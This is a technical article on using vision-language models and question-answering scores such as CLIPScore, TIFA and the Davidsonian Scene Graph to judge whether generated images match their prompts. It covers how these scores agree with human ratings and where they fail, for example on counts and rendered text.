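# Vision-language models and question-answering scores as judges of whether generated images match their prompts

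## Checking a picture against its prompt: the task and the measures of agreement

A text-to-image generator, such as Stable Diffusion, DALL-E or Midjourney, turns a written description, called the prompt, into a picture. The most direct way for developers to find out how often a generator draws what the prompt asks for is to have people rate its pictures, but this is slow and expensive. Other models therefore now do much of the rating. They take a picture and its prompt and return a score. The model whose answers produce this score is called the judge. Researchers use the score to rank generators and developers use it to train them, so the judge's errors can affect both the rankings and the generators themselves.

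### Faithfulness, quality and preference

Prompt faithfulness is the degree to which an image shows what its prompt asks for, apart from how good it looks. A superb photograph is unfaithful if it shows the wrong number of dogs. Older automatic metrics, such as the Inception Score and the Fréchet Inception Distance, measure only image quality and do not use the prompt. To test their question-based scoring method in *TIFA*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) collected ratings and told the raters to judge faithfulness, not image quality. The more recent *DynEval* (2026) has a judge assess both, because two pictures can be equally faithful while one looks far worse.

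When people choose between two pictures, their preference reflects both faithfulness to the prompt and looks. Ban, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Arena-T2I Hard*, compared preference with faithfulness using a public arena, a website where users enter prompts and vote on the resulting pictures. They took 310 long prompts from the arena and scored eleven commercial generators by the share of yes/no checks each passed. Recraft-v4 ranked 29th in the arena but fourth of the eleven in faithfulness, at 0.787, while hunyuan-image-3.0 ranked 15th in the arena but tenth in faithfulness, at 0.609. Some of this gap may arise because the researchers chose difficult prompts, whereas the arena's ranking also covers easy ones. Another caveat is that a model did the checking, though it matched a human annotator on 93.0% of the answers in a separate test of 1,810 questions.

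Suppose a generator is given the prompt "three white cups to the left of a red teapot" and returns a sharp, well-lit picture of four white cups to the left of a red teapot. The prompt is compositional, meaning that it combines several objects, counts, attributes or relations that must all be right together. It has six atoms, the smallest parts that one can check: the cups, the teapot, the count, the two colours and the relation "to the left of". Only the count is wrong, so a judge that reports the share of correct atoms should give 5/6, or about 0.83, while one that gives a yes-or-no verdict on the whole prompt should give a no.

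Counting is hard for a judge because three cups and four cups look much alike. The judge has to tell each cup from its neighbours, leave out any cup that is not white, and compare the total with the exact number in the prompt. To check a spatial relation, it has to locate both objects and keep track of which is which, since a picture with the teapot wrongly placed on the left would contain the same objects. To check attribute binding, it has to match each property to the right object. Three red cups beside a white teapot would have the right objects and colours, but with the colours swapped.

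### How a model answers a question about a picture

A vision-language model (VLM) takes an image and text as input and produces text. In a typical design, one part of the model divides the image into small patches and converts them into lists of numbers. A language model takes these lists and the input text and predicts the next word. Visual question answering (VQA) is the task of answering a written question about an image, and a VLM used for this task is called a VQA model. The VLM that a scoring method uses is called its backbone, and researchers can replace it without changing the method.

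Before the model writes a word, it assigns every entry in its vocabulary a raw score z. A standard formula, the softmax, turns these scores into probabilities:

P("yes") = exp(z_yes) / (sum of exp(z) over the whole vocabulary)

Suppose the question about the example picture is "Are there three cups?", and the raw scores are 2.0 for "yes", 1.0 for "no" and negligible for everything else. The probability of "yes" is then 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or 0.73. This probability gives a graded score that preserves the uncertainty lost when a model outputs only its most likely answer, "yes". TIFA uses a list of questions about parts of the prompt, while VQAScore, from *Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation* (Lin, Pathak and colleagues, 2024), uses the yes-probability for one question about the whole prompt.

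The yes-probability is the probability that the model's next word is "yes". Pictures that score 0.73 do not necessarily match their prompts 73% of the time. Learning how the score relates to the actual match rate requires comparing it with human judgments.

### CLIPScore and the bag of words

Before question answering came into use, the common measure of an image's faithfulness to its prompt was CLIPScore, which Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021) built to grade captions for existing photographs. It uses CLIP, a model trained on 400 million pairs of images and captions from the web. CLIP has one encoder for images and another for text. Each encoder turns its input into a single vector, called an embedding, which is a list of 512 numbers in the version that Hessel and colleagues used. Training moves the embeddings of matching pairs closer together and those of mismatched pairs farther apart.

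The score is the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. With c for the text and v for the image:

CLIPScore = 2.5 × max(cos(c, v), 0)

The factor of 2.5 is there for convenience, to stretch the cosines, which in practice ran only from about 0 to about 0.4, over the range from 0 to 1. On one set of expert ratings of captions, CLIPScore agreed with human judgment more closely than the older measures, which needed several human-written captions for comparison.

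The meaning of an image-generation prompt depends more on how the words fit together, which CLIP handles badly. In *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words*, Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022) showed models an image with two captions that differed only in word order, such as "the horse is eating the grass" and "the grass is eating the horse". Guessing would be right 50% of the time. CLIP chose the right caption 56% of the time for spatial relations, 61% for verbs, and 62% when the captions swapped attributes between two objects. It behaved much as if a caption were an unordered bag of words. The researchers attributed this to training, in which a model has to find the right caption among many unrelated ones and seldom needs word order to do so. Consistent with this, retrieval scores fell only slightly when they shuffled the words.

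In *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025) trained simple classifiers on CLIP's embeddings to name the colour of a given object in a two-object scene. On simple rendered shapes, the classifiers were right 96% of the time from the image embedding and almost always from the text embedding. But CLIP itself scored only 0.50 to 0.56, close to chance, when matching images to captions on three synthetic datasets. So each embedding records which colour belongs to which object, but comparing the two embeddings loses this information. A linear transformation of the text embeddings partly corrected the problem.

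Kang, Song and colleagues (2025) reached a more pessimistic conclusion in *Is CLIP ideal?*, proving that no shared space with cosine scoring can represent basic content correctly and also get any one of attribute binding, spatial relations or negation right. If the embedding of "cup and teapot" must lie close to "cup" and to "teapot" and far from everything else, it has to be a sum of the two, and that sum is the same whichever colour goes with which object. The proof concerns an idealised space that must satisfy its conditions for every combination of concepts. It sets no error rate for a real model, so it is compatible with the improvement that Koishigarina and colleagues found. For the cups and the teapot, either result is a reason not to rely on plain CLIPScore to detect swapped colours.

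Other scorers learn from people's choices between pictures. PickScore, from *Pick-a-Pic* (2023), was trained on more than 500,000 choices by users, the *ImageReward* (2023) scorer on comparisons by paid annotators, and the Human Preference Score (HPS) on choices in an online community of image makers. These scorers remain in use, for instance in *Disagreement-Aware Distribution Matching Distillation for Few-Step Diffusion Models* (2026). But they combine attractiveness, realism and match with the prompt into one number, as *GenEval* (2023) points out, so they measure preference more than faithfulness.

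### Comparing a judge with people

Tests of a judge usually begin with human ratings of the same images. Hu and colleagues had two people rate each of 800 images, made from 160 prompts, on a scale from 1 to 5, and averaged the two ratings. Their guidelines gave objects more weight than attributes or relations, and if an object was missing, all its attributes counted as missing too. Lin and colleagues used three raters per image and a scale that described each step, from "Does not match at all" to "Matches exactly", with 2 meaning significant discrepancies and 4 meaning a few minor ones. The picture with four cups could reasonably get a 2 or a 4, depending on whether the rater thinks a wrong count is minor.

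Disagreement of this kind limits what any judge can achieve. Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement among raters, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Hu and colleagues report 0.67, and Lin and colleagues report 0.72 for images. Agreement depends heavily on how raters are asked. *Revisiting Text-to-Image Evaluation with Gecko* (Wiles, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) collected about 108,000 annotations in four ways: a five-point scale, a mark for each word of the prompt, yes/no questions about the prompt's parts, and a choice between two images side by side. Alpha ranged from 0.66 to 0.82 for the word marks, but it fell to 0.36 for one generator on the five-point scale and stayed under 0.5 in six of twelve side-by-side comparisons. The ranking of the generators could also change with the method. On one set of prompts, Google's Imagen had the lowest average on the five-point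 scale, while Stable Diffusion 1.5 had the lowest on the yes/no questions.

Once the ratings exist, a statistic sums up how closely the judge follows them. This is its human agreement, and papers use several versions:

- Pearson's coefficient measures how nearly the judge's scores and the human ratings lie on a straight line.
- Spearman's coefficient is the same calculation on ranks, so only the order counts. Hu and colleagues measured 0.33 for CLIPScore.
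- Kendall's tau goes through all pairs of images. In its simplest form it is the number of pairs that people and judge put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by all pairs.
- Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs on which people and judge agree, ties included.
- AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) serves where people only marked images as matching or not. It is the chance that a random matching image scores higher than a random non-matching one, with 0.5 for guessing. CLIPScore came to 0.49 on one such set in the tests by Lin and colleagues.

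Pairwise accuracy is designed to handle ties, which are common on a five-point scale. Deutsch, Foster and Freitag (2023) studied the same problem in machine translation in *Ties Matter*. In their example, people give four of six items the same rating and the other two higher, different ratings. One metric reproduces the ties but swaps the top two items, so it gets 1 of the 15 pairs wrong. Another gives all six items different scores and gets 6 pairs wrong. A common form of Kendall's tau is about the same for both metrics, at 0.78 and 0.77, while their pairwise accuracy is 0.93 and 0.60. Because a judge with finely graded scores rarely produces exact ties, Deutsch and colleagues added a calibration step that treats two scores as tied if they differ by less than a threshold, chosen to give the best agreement. The resulting percentages need careful interpretation. In one of their datasets, people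 tied 53% of the pairs, so a metric that called every pair a tie would score 53%.

The choice of statistic can decide which method scores higher. Lin and colleagues compared the Davidsonian Scene Graph, a decomposed score that combines separate questions about the parts of a prompt, with VQAScore, a holistic score that asks one question about the whole prompt. They used the same backbone for both and tested them on the 800 images from the TIFA study. The decomposed score had a higher Pearson coefficient (0.63 to 0.59) but a lower pairwise accuracy (61.8% to 70.1%). A likely reason is that a handful of yes/no answers yields few distinct values, so many images tie, and calibration can add ties but cannot break them.

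All these statistics ignore the level of the scores. Here are five pictures with invented numbers:

| Picture | Human rating (1 to 5) | Same rating on a scale from 0 to 1 | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.00 | 0.80 |
| B | 2 | 0.25 | 0.84 |
| C | 3 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| D | 4 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| E | 5 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

The judge ranks the pictures in the same order as people do, so Spearman, Kendall and pairwise accuracy all equal 1, and even Pearson's coefficient is above 0.99. But the average score is 0.50 from people and 0.88 from the judge. A developer who accepted every picture the judge scored above 0.75 would accept picture A, which does not match its prompt at all.

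Something similar happens with real data. Lin and colleagues list average human ratings and average VQAScores for six image generators on prompts that involve counting. The two rankings agree, except that two generators tie in the human ratings. Stable Diffusion 2.1 came last on both, with a VQAScore of 0.68 and a human average of 2.4 out of 5, which would be 0.35 on a scale from 0 to 1. A yes-probability and a five-point rating have no common unit, so this gap doesn't matter if one only compares generators, but it misleads anyone who reads 0.68 as "about two thirds right".

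### What the score is for

How much agreement is enough depends on how the score is used. When comparing generators, researchers average the score over many prompts, so random errors largely cancel. Averaging over the 527 prompts that Lin and colleagues used reduces independent errors by a factor of about 23. It does not reduce errors that are always in the same direction, so a judge that overlooks wrong counts will overrate a generator whose main weakness is counting, however many prompts are used.

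Picking the best of several images for one prompt is harder than ranking generators, because errors on single images don't average out. If eight images all show white cups to the left of a red teapot and differ only in the number of cups, a judge that cannot count is choosing at random. The relevant evidence is therefore agreement on individual images for the same prompt. Deutsch and colleagues likewise consider agreement on single items closer to the uses in which a metric improves the output. Success at ranking generators does not establish this agreement. Wiles and colleagues tested scores on ordering generators, choosing between two images and rating one image, and found that a score could do better at one task and worse at another.

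Training a generator on the score, usually by reinforcement learning, demands the most of the judge. It must accurately score pictures that nobody has rated yet, while each training step changes the generator in whatever way raises the score.

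## TIFA: a list of questions for every prompt

TIFA, short for Text-to-Image Faithfulness evaluation with question Answering, turns a prompt into a list of questions, has a VQA model answer them from the picture, and scores the picture by the share answered as expected. Hu and colleagues took the idea from research on automatic summaries, where a model can write a fluent summary of a news article and still get the facts wrong. To detect such errors, Wang, Cho and Lewis (2020), in *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries*, had one model write questions about the summary and another answer them twice, once from the summary and once from the article. In their example, a summary of a rugby report names Kevin Sinfield as the player who scored his first try of the season, while the report names Joel Moon. On one set of news summaries, the method's scores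 had a Pearson correlation of 0.55 with human judgments, against 0.30 for the best of the older measures. Durmus, He and Diab (2020), in *FEQA*, built a similar check.

Wang and colleagues noted that the procedure would also work for images if a model could answer questions about them. TIFA treats the prompt as a summary of the picture, so the questions come from the prompt and the answers from the picture. The score therefore generally does not reflect things in the picture that the prompt never mentioned. If the picture of the cups and the teapot also contained an elephant, none of the questions would be about it, and the score would stay the same.

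### Writing and filtering the questions

Hu and colleagues used GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, to write the questions. They gave it 15 examples that they had worked out by hand, and it completes three steps in one pass:

1. It extracts the prompt's elements, such as nouns, verbs, adjectives and short phrases. These correspond roughly to atoms.
2. It sorts them into 12 categories: object, animal or human, food, activity, attribute, counting, colour, material, spatial relation, location, shape and other.
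3. It writes two questions about each element. One is a yes/no question to which a faithful picture gives the answer "yes". The other is a multiple-choice question with the element as the right answer.

For the word "three" in "a photo of three dogs", the questions are "are there three dogs?" and "how many dogs are there?", with the choices 1, 2, 3 and 4.

GPT-3 sometimes generates questions that can't be answered from the prompt. To filter these out, a second language model, UnifiedQA, answers every question using only the prompt, once in free form and once by choosing from the listed options. TIFA keeps a question only if the chosen option matches GPT-3's answer and the free-form answer is close enough to it in wording. When people checked 1,000 of the remaining questions, they found only 7 unreasonable. But the filter checks each question separately, so it doesn't remove duplicates or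 questions about the properties of objects missing from the image. *Davidsonian Scene Graph* (Cho, Hu and colleagues, 2023) aims to fix both problems.

### Computing the score

A VQA model then answers the surviving questions from the picture. Some VQA models cannot handle multiple choice directly. In that case TIFA takes the model's free answer and selects the choice closest to it in meaning. With T for the prompt, I for the image and N for the number of questions, the score is:

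TIFA(T, I) = (1/N) × (sum over all questions i of 1[aᵢ = Aᵢ])

Here Aᵢ is the expected answer, aᵢ is the VQA model's answer, and the bracket is 1 if the two answers are equal and 0 otherwise.

For the prompt "three white cups to the left of a red teapot", the questions might look like this. The last column gives the result for the picture with four cups, if the VQA model makes no mistakes.

| Element | Category | Yes/no question | Multiple-choice question | Answered as expected |
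|---|---|---|---|---|
| cups | object | Are there cups? | What is next to the teapot? | 2 of 2 |
| teapot | object | Is there a teapot? | What is next to the cups? | 2 of 2 |
| three | counting | Are there three cups? | How many cups are there? | 0 of 2 |
| white | colour | Are the cups white? | What colour are the cups? | 2 of 2 |
| red | colour | Is the teapot red? | What colour is the teapot? | 2 of 2 |
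| to the left of | spatial relation | Are the cups to the left of the teapot? | On which side of the teapot are the cups? | 2 of 2 |

The score is 10/12, or 0.83. If the VQA model miscounted the four cups as three, the score would be 1. If it answered "yes" to "Are there three cups?" but "four" to "How many cups are there?", the score would be 11/12, or 0.92.

In practice, the elements of a prompt do not always carry equal weight. In an example from Hu and colleagues, the prompt is "A wet dog standing on a beach next to the ocean." GPT-3 generates 12 questions, and the filter removes one about the ocean and one about standing. The image shows a dry dog that is not standing, so it fails both questions about wetness and the one remaining question about standing, and scores 7/10. The dry coat lowers the score twice as much as the wrong posture only because the filter happened to remove a question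 about posture.

An average also makes a serious error look small. A picture with four cups is useless to somebody who needs exactly three, yet it scores 0.83, and it would score 0.92 if the prompt had twice as many elements. Averaging over many pictures hides even more. A generator that gets one element in six wrong in every picture averages 0.83, and so does one that draws five pictures out of six perfectly and fails the sixth completely, although the first never produces a fully correct picture. Developers can still see where a picture failed by looking at the answers to the separate questions. The later Soft-TIFA, as *SVGFaith* (2026) describes it, can instead combine graded answers with a geometric mean, which drops sharply if any answer is near zero.

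### The TIFA v1.0 benchmark

Hu and colleagues also published a fixed set of prompts and questions, TIFA v1.0, so that different groups could compare their generators. It has 4,081 prompts, with an average length of 10.5 words. 2,000 are captions from COCO, a large public collection of captioned photographs, and the rest come from three earlier sets of test prompts. Because OpenAI could change GPT-3 without notice, the researchers also released an open model, based on LLaMA 2, that writes questions for new prompts.

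The benchmark has 25,829 questions. Two thirds are yes/no questions, about one per element. There are only about half as many multiple-choice questions, because GPT-3 did not always write one and the filter removed others. The expected answer to the yes/no questions is "yes", so a VQA model biased toward answering "yes" would inflate the scores, though the multiple-choice questions partly reduce this problem.

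Counting accounts for only 986 questions, or just under 4%, and spatial relations for 2,265, or about 9%. A generator that got every count wrong would lose only about four points out of 100 overall. Category scores are therefore much more informative than the overall score about the errors that are hardest to avoid. Stable Diffusion 2.1, the best of the seven generators in the original study, scored 82.0% overall and 88.5% on materials, but 76.1% on spatial relations and 73.3% on counting.

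### Agreement with human ratings

To compare TIFA with people, Hu and colleagues used the 800 rated images described earlier. Five generators (minDALL-E, VQ-Diffusion and three versions of Stable Diffusion) had each produced one image for each of the same 160 benchmark prompts. Twenty graduate students rated the images. They saw the five images for a prompt side by side and were instructed to give ratings that reflected how they would rank them. Later papers call this set TIFA160, and it has become a standard test for new judges.

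Spearman's coefficient between TIFA and the human ratings was 0.60 with the best VQA model, against 0.33 for CLIPScore. Another kind of measure, which has a model caption the picture and compares the caption with the prompt, reached at most 0.34. The result for TIFA depended on which VQA model answered the questions:

| VQA model | Spearman's coefficient with human ratings | Share of answers matching people's answers |
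|---|---|---|
| ViLT | 0.493 | 76.1% |
| OFA | 0.496 | 77.1% |
| GIT | 0.545 | 79.1% |
| BLIP-2 | 0.559 | 81.0% |
| mPLUG | 0.597 | 84.5% |

Even the weakest of the five models clearly beat CLIPScore, and the models that answered more accurately also gave scores closer to the ratings. Hu and colleagues made mPLUG the default partly because of these results, so its 0.60 is the best of five results on the same images and may slightly overstate how well it performs.

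The rating guidelines probably also raised TIFA's agreement with the human raters. Raters counted the elements in the prompt and how many of them the picture got wrong. A picture with one or two wrong elements got a 4 if these were no more than a third of the total. It got a 3 if up to half were wrong and a 2 if more than half were. The picture with four cups has one wrong element out of six, so it would get a 4. That is 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1, not far from TIFA's 0.83. The ratings are close to a share of correct elements, and a wrong count lowers both the rating and the TIFA score only slightly. Raters who thought that a wrong count ruined the picture would have agreed with TIFA less.

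*DEPICT* (Ramos, Silva and colleagues, 2026) reports a comparison that fits this explanation. With one modern backbone, the Spearman coefficients of decomposed scores were 0.09 to 0.22 higher on TIFA160 than on GenAI-Bench, another set of rated images. The coefficients of the holistic VQAScore differed by only 0.04. The two sets also differ in their prompts and generators, so the guidelines may not be the only reason.

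Cho and colleagues got coefficients lower than 0.60 when they tried TIFA's questions on the same 160 prompts with three VQA models. Their coefficients ranged from 0.35 to 0.46, and the lowest came from mPLUG, the model that had produced the original 0.60. They describe collecting their own ratings, so this was not an exact repetition, but the size of the gap suggests that the result is sensitive to details of the setup.

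Newer models do better. Chen, Ross and colleagues (2025), in *Multimodal Language Models as Text-to-Image Model Evaluators*, had a single open VLM write, filter and answer TIFA-style questions. Across five such VLMs, the coefficient on TIFA160 ranged from 0.58 to 0.66. This is some evidence for Hu and colleagues' expectation that TIFA would improve as its component models did.

### Errors of the image and errors of the judge

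A failed question can mean that the image is wrong or that the VQA model misread it. To separate the two, Hu and colleagues had people answer 1,029 of the questions on 126 of the images. Two people answered each question, and a third settled any disagreement. They could also choose "None of the above". Agreement was high, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.88, compared with 0.67 for the overall ratings. People apparently agree more easily on specific questions about an image than on how well the whole image matches its prompt.

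The researchers then looked at the questions to which the VQA model had given an unexpected answer. They attributed the error to the picture if people also gave an unexpected answer, and to the VQA model if people gave the expected one. With mPLUG, the VQA model caused less than a quarter of the failures, so when TIFA with mPLUG reports an error, the picture usually does contain one.

However, this split covers only failed questions, so it leaves out errors in the picture that the VQA model missed. A rough calculation suggests it missed some. The five generators failed about 22% of the questions on the full benchmark. If they failed the same share here, fewer than 6 questions in 100 were false alarms, but mPLUG's answers differed from people's on 15.5 in 100. In the other ten or so, either mPLUG accepted something that people rejected, or both rejected it but gave different answers, as when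 a person chose "None of the above". The published figures do not show how many of these were missed errors.

VQA models are especially likely to miss errors in the number of objects. Cho and colleagues found that PaLI, the strongest VQA model in their tests, was wrong on about 40% of counting questions. A judge like this would often give the picture with four cups too high a score.

### Why real photographs do not score 100%

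Hu and colleagues also ran TIFA on the photographs that the 2,000 COCO captions describe. The photographs scored higher than any generator's pictures but fell short of 100%. The researchers attribute the shortfall to crowd workers' mistakes in some captions and to VQA models misreading some photographs. Because a faithful picture can lose points in these ways, the photographs' score is a better guide than 100% to what a good generator can reach.

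On material, colour and location, however, the generated pictures scored about as well as the photographs or slightly better. Hu and colleagues left open whether this was noise or a flaw in the measurement. It may be because a generator given the prompt "red bus" makes the bus plainly red, while the bus in a photograph may be faded or half in shadow.

The photographs also serve as a control. The generators' scores fell quickly once a prompt named more than five objects, people, animals or foods, while the photographs' scores stayed about level as the number rose. So most of the fall probably came from the generators, not from the VQA model making more mistakes on crowded scenes.

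### Old scores and new generators

Early generators scored from 58% for AttnGAN (2017) to 82% for Stable Diffusion 2.1, and Hu and colleagues later reported 85% for its successor, SDXL. In *Presence Is Not Faithfulness*, Ma, Yang and Chen (2026) ran a similar test in which GPT-5.5 wrote and answered the questions. Five generators averaged between 92% and 98.5%, and 168 of the 200 images had a perfect score. Better generators only partly explain the higher scores, since DALL-E 2, a 2022 model, reached 94.5% in the same test.

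Many of the perfect scores were also undeserved. Ma and colleagues used prompts with figures of speech, such as an island "shaped like a fat dragon standing up". An image of an actual dragon is wrong for this prompt, but it gets credit on a question asking whether there is a dragon. The researchers built a second score that penalises such mistakes, and it had practically no correlation with the TIFA-style score (Spearman's ρ = −0.04).

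### The suggestion to train on the score

Hu and colleagues proposed in 2023 that TIFA could be used to pick the best of several pictures and to train generators by reinforcement learning. They argued that it was fast enough for both. Scoring one picture with mPLUG took about 1.6 seconds, which is too slow for filtering billions of web images but much faster than generators could then draw one. They did not test whether the score would stay accurate during training. If a VQA model mistakes four cups for three, training on its answers won't teach a generator to draw the right number.

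## The Davidsonian Scene Graph: questions that depend on one another

TIFA treats each question as independent of the others. Cho and colleagues designed the Davidsonian Scene Graph (DSG) to fix several problems with this approach. Some questions are compound, so a "no" to "is there a blue motorcycle?" could mean that the motorcycle is missing or only that it is the wrong colour. Some are duplicates, such as "is there a motorcycle?" and "what type of vehicle is this?", so one part of the prompt counts twice. Others ask about details that the language model invented. VQA models also give contradictory answers. One answered "no" when asked whether a picture contained a car, then "yes" when asked whether the car was playing soccer.

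### From prompt to graph

Cho and colleagues want a set of questions to meet four requirements:

- Atomic: each question covers a single fact.
- Complete: together, the questions cover everything in the prompt and nothing else.
- Unique: no two questions test the same fact.
- Validly dependent: if a question only makes sense when the answer to another is "yes", it counts only in that case.

The name refers to the philosopher Donald Davidson, who analysed a sentence such as "Jones buttered the toast in the bathroom" as several simple claims about one event: it was a buttering, Jones did it, it was done to the toast, and it took place in the bathroom. DSG similarly divides a prompt into statements that are each true or false of the picture and cannot be divided further.

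DSG writes each statement as a tuple, a short ordered list. An entity, meaning an object or a part of one, takes one entry, as in (teapot). An attribute takes two, the property and the entity that has it, as in (red, teapot). Counts are also treated as attributes. A relation takes three entries, the relation and the two entities in order, as in (left of, cups, teapot). A global feature, such as bright lighting, applies to the whole picture and takes one entry. Because every attribute is listed with its entity, "red teapot" and "red cups" produce different tuples, but the VQA model still has to tell the two apart in the picture.

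The tuples form a graph with arrows from parents to children, and a child is worth checking only if all its parents are true. For example, (teapot) is the parent of (red, teapot), and (left of, cups, teapot) has two parents, one for each object. No chain of arrows leads back to its starting point, so the questions can always be ordered with parents before children.

A language model builds the graph in three steps, with separate instructions and worked examples for each:

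1. It lists the tuples in the prompt and numbers them. The instructions forbid repeated tuples and anything that the prompt does not explicitly describe.
2. It rewrites each tuple as a yes/no question.
3. It lists the numbers of each tuple's parents.

Cho and colleagues used Google's PaLM 2 for this. They found that three steps worked better than one, because each step had room for more than 20 examples, while a single request for the whole graph had room for fewer than 10. Three experts had to agree that every example met the four requirements.

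### Scoring with dependencies

For "three white cups to the left of a red teapot", DSG should produce six questions. The table gives scores for two pictures, assuming the VQA model makes no mistakes. One shows four white cups to the left of a red teapot, and the other three white cups and no teapot.

| No. | Tuple | Question | Parents | Four cups, teapot | Three cups, no teapot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
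| 1 | (cups) | Are there cups? | none | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | (teapot) | Is there a teapot? | none | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | (three, cups) | Are there three cups? | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | (white, cups) | Are the cups white? | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | (red, teapot) | Is the teapot red? | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 6 | (left of, cups, teapot) | Are the cups to the left of the teapot? | 1 and 2 | 1 | 0 |
| | | | Score | 5/6 | 3/6 |

The main text of the paper says that questions are skipped when a parent question is answered "no", which could mean that they count as failures or that they are left out of the average. The code that Cho, Hu and colleagues (2023) released counts them as failures. It runs the VQA model on every question, sets a question's result to 0 if any of its parents has a 0, and divides the total by the full number of questions. *Who Evaluates the Evaluations?* (2024), a later comparison of such metrics, describes the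 same rule. If the two questions about the missing teapot were left out instead, the second picture would score 3/4. If the program ignored dependencies and the VQA model answered "yes" to both, the picture would score 5/6, the same as the picture with one cup too many.

The rule makes an object count for more when the prompt describes it in more detail. A missing teapot lowers the score by three of the six points, and missing cups would lower it by four. This follows the guideline that Hu and colleagues gave their raters, under which a missing object's attributes count as missing too. The rule also amplifies some of the judge's mistakes. If the VQA model fails to detect the teapot in a perfect picture, the score falls to 3/6, even if the model would have answered the other two questions about the teapot correctly.

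Cho and colleagues compared the three ways of handling dependencies, with Google's PaLI as the VQA model. They measured how closely the scores followed ratings of whole images, and how often the separate answers matched people's:

| Handling of questions whose parent failed | Spearman's coefficient with ratings | Answers matching people's |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as "no" | 0.571 | 73.8% |
| Leave them out of the average | 0.561 | 71.4% |
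| Ignore the dependency | 0.570 | 65.2% |

The dependencies made almost no difference to the correlation, probably because a picture without its teapot fails the question about the teapot and so tends to rank low anyway. The dependencies did bring the separate answers closer to people's, and Cho and colleagues conclude that people take dependencies into account implicitly. But the annotators had been told to mark a question as invalid when its object was missing, so they were following much the same rule as the program. The dependencies are therefore more useful for helping a developer find out what went wrong from the separate answers than for ranking pictures.

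### The quality of the questions

Two experts compared DSG's questions with those from TIFA and VQ²A, another automatic question generator, for 30 of the 160 TIFA prompts. GPT-3.5 then repeated their check for duplicate questions on all 160.

| | TIFA | VQ²A | DSG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic questions (experts, 30 prompts) | 78.5% | 3.9% | 96.5% |
| Unique questions (experts, 30 prompts) | 65.4% | 89.5% | 97.5% |
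| Unique questions (GPT-3.5, 160 prompts) | 73.4% | 79.8% | 90.5% |

TIFA's uniqueness is low mostly because it asks two questions per element. Hu and colleagues report an average of 4.3 elements and 6.3 questions per prompt, so if every element counted once, about 68% of the questions would be unique, which is close to what the experts found. DSG drops the second question, which was meant to make the score less sensitive to wording. Without multiple-choice questions, it also has nothing to offset a VQA model's bias toward "yes".

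GPT-3.5 made mistakes as a checker. For a prompt about an ostrich standing on a couch, it treated "Is the ostrich standing?" and "Is the ostrich on the couch?" as duplicates, though an ostrich on a couch could be sitting. The expert figures are therefore more reliable for each prompt, but they come from a small sample.

To test completeness, three experts compared DSG's questions for 30 of the 160 prompts with tuples that people had written by hand. The questions covered every human-written tuple, and 92.2% of the questions matched one. Some of the unmatched questions were harmless differences in detail. For "a table topped with bags of luggage and purses", DSG included a separate question about whether the purses were on the table, which the human annotation left implicit. Others could not be answered by looking at an image, such as whether an enclosure belongs to the giraffes in it. All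 the dependencies between questions were valid for these 30 prompts, and an automatic check found that 99% were valid across all 160.

### Where VQA models agree with people

A well-written question is useful only if the VQA model can answer it. To test this on more varied prompts, Cho and colleagues assembled DSG-1k, a set of 1,060. It contains the 160 TIFA prompts and 100 from each of nine other collections, which include long descriptions, counting tasks, human poses, absurd scenes such as a man riding a jet ski through the desert, and prompts from real users of image generators. Only 190 of the 8,258 questions in DSG-1k concern counts, so a weakness in counting hardly affects the overall score either.

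Three models each generated an image for every prompt: Stable Diffusion 2.1 and variants of two Google models, Imagen and MUSE. Three people and three VQA models answered each question about each image. PaLI's answers matched the human answers most often, on 73.8% of the questions, compared with 72.1% for mPLUG and 70.4% for InstructBLIP.

The next table breaks down PaLI's result by question type. The last two columns give the share of questions that the pictures passed, averaged over the three generators, first with PaLI answering and then with people answering. The match rates are averaged over questions and the pass rates over pictures, so the columns are not exactly consistent with each other.

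| Type of question | PaLI's answers matching people's | Passed, PaLI answering | Passed, people answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 84% | 84% | 75% |
| Whole objects | 83% | 84% | 71% |
| Spatial relations | 78% | 68% | 54% |
| Counts | 67% | 77% | 48% |
| Global features | 47% | 92% | 48% |
| Style | 21% | 80% | 16% |
| Rendered text | 14% | 71% | 3% |

PaLI passed more than people did in every row. For counts, the difference is 29 points and the two disagreed on 33% of answers, so most of the disagreements must have been cases in which PaLI accepted a number that people rejected. Cho and colleagues give a higher error rate, about 40%, in their discussion and say that VQA models struggle to count reliably even to five.

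On questions about rendered text, meaning words that the picture is supposed to contain, the models did worse than guessing, which Cho and colleagues put at about 40%. The best model, mPLUG, matched people's answers 25% of the time. PaLI answered "yes" almost every time the picture contained any text, but the generators of the time nearly always garbled the words. Answering "no" to every such question would have matched people's answers much more often.

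Cho and colleagues also tried specialised tools for these two weaknesses. For counting prompts, they had an object detector draw a box around each instance of the object and answered "yes" if the number of boxes was right. Agreement with people fell slightly, from 66.1% to 64.9%. For prompts that asked for text in the image, a program that reads such text raised agreement from 60.3% to 66.8%. These percentages cover all the questions about such prompts, so they can't be compared with the 14% in the table.

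### Misreadings and matters of opinion

Wrong counts and misread words are errors of perception. People can check how many cups are in a picture, and a better VQA model should count them correctly more often. Disagreements about style and global features are often matters of opinion. One prompt asked for a "highly detailed" cyberpunk city, and Cho and colleagues asked three people whether the picture was highly detailed. Two said no and one said yes, as did PaLI. The raters split the same way over whether a set of drawings was "elegant". In such cases there is no correct answer for a stronger model to find, so a mismatch with the majority does not show that the VQA model misread the picture.

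Other questions have better and worse answers, but ordinary raters may not know them. Someone who has seen the films of Studio Ghibli, the Japanese animation studio, can more easily judge whether a tower is in its style. Some answers also depend on how the question is interpreted. PaLI answered yes when asked whether a sign said "no dogs", while people answered no, apparently because they took the question to mean that the sign should say only that.

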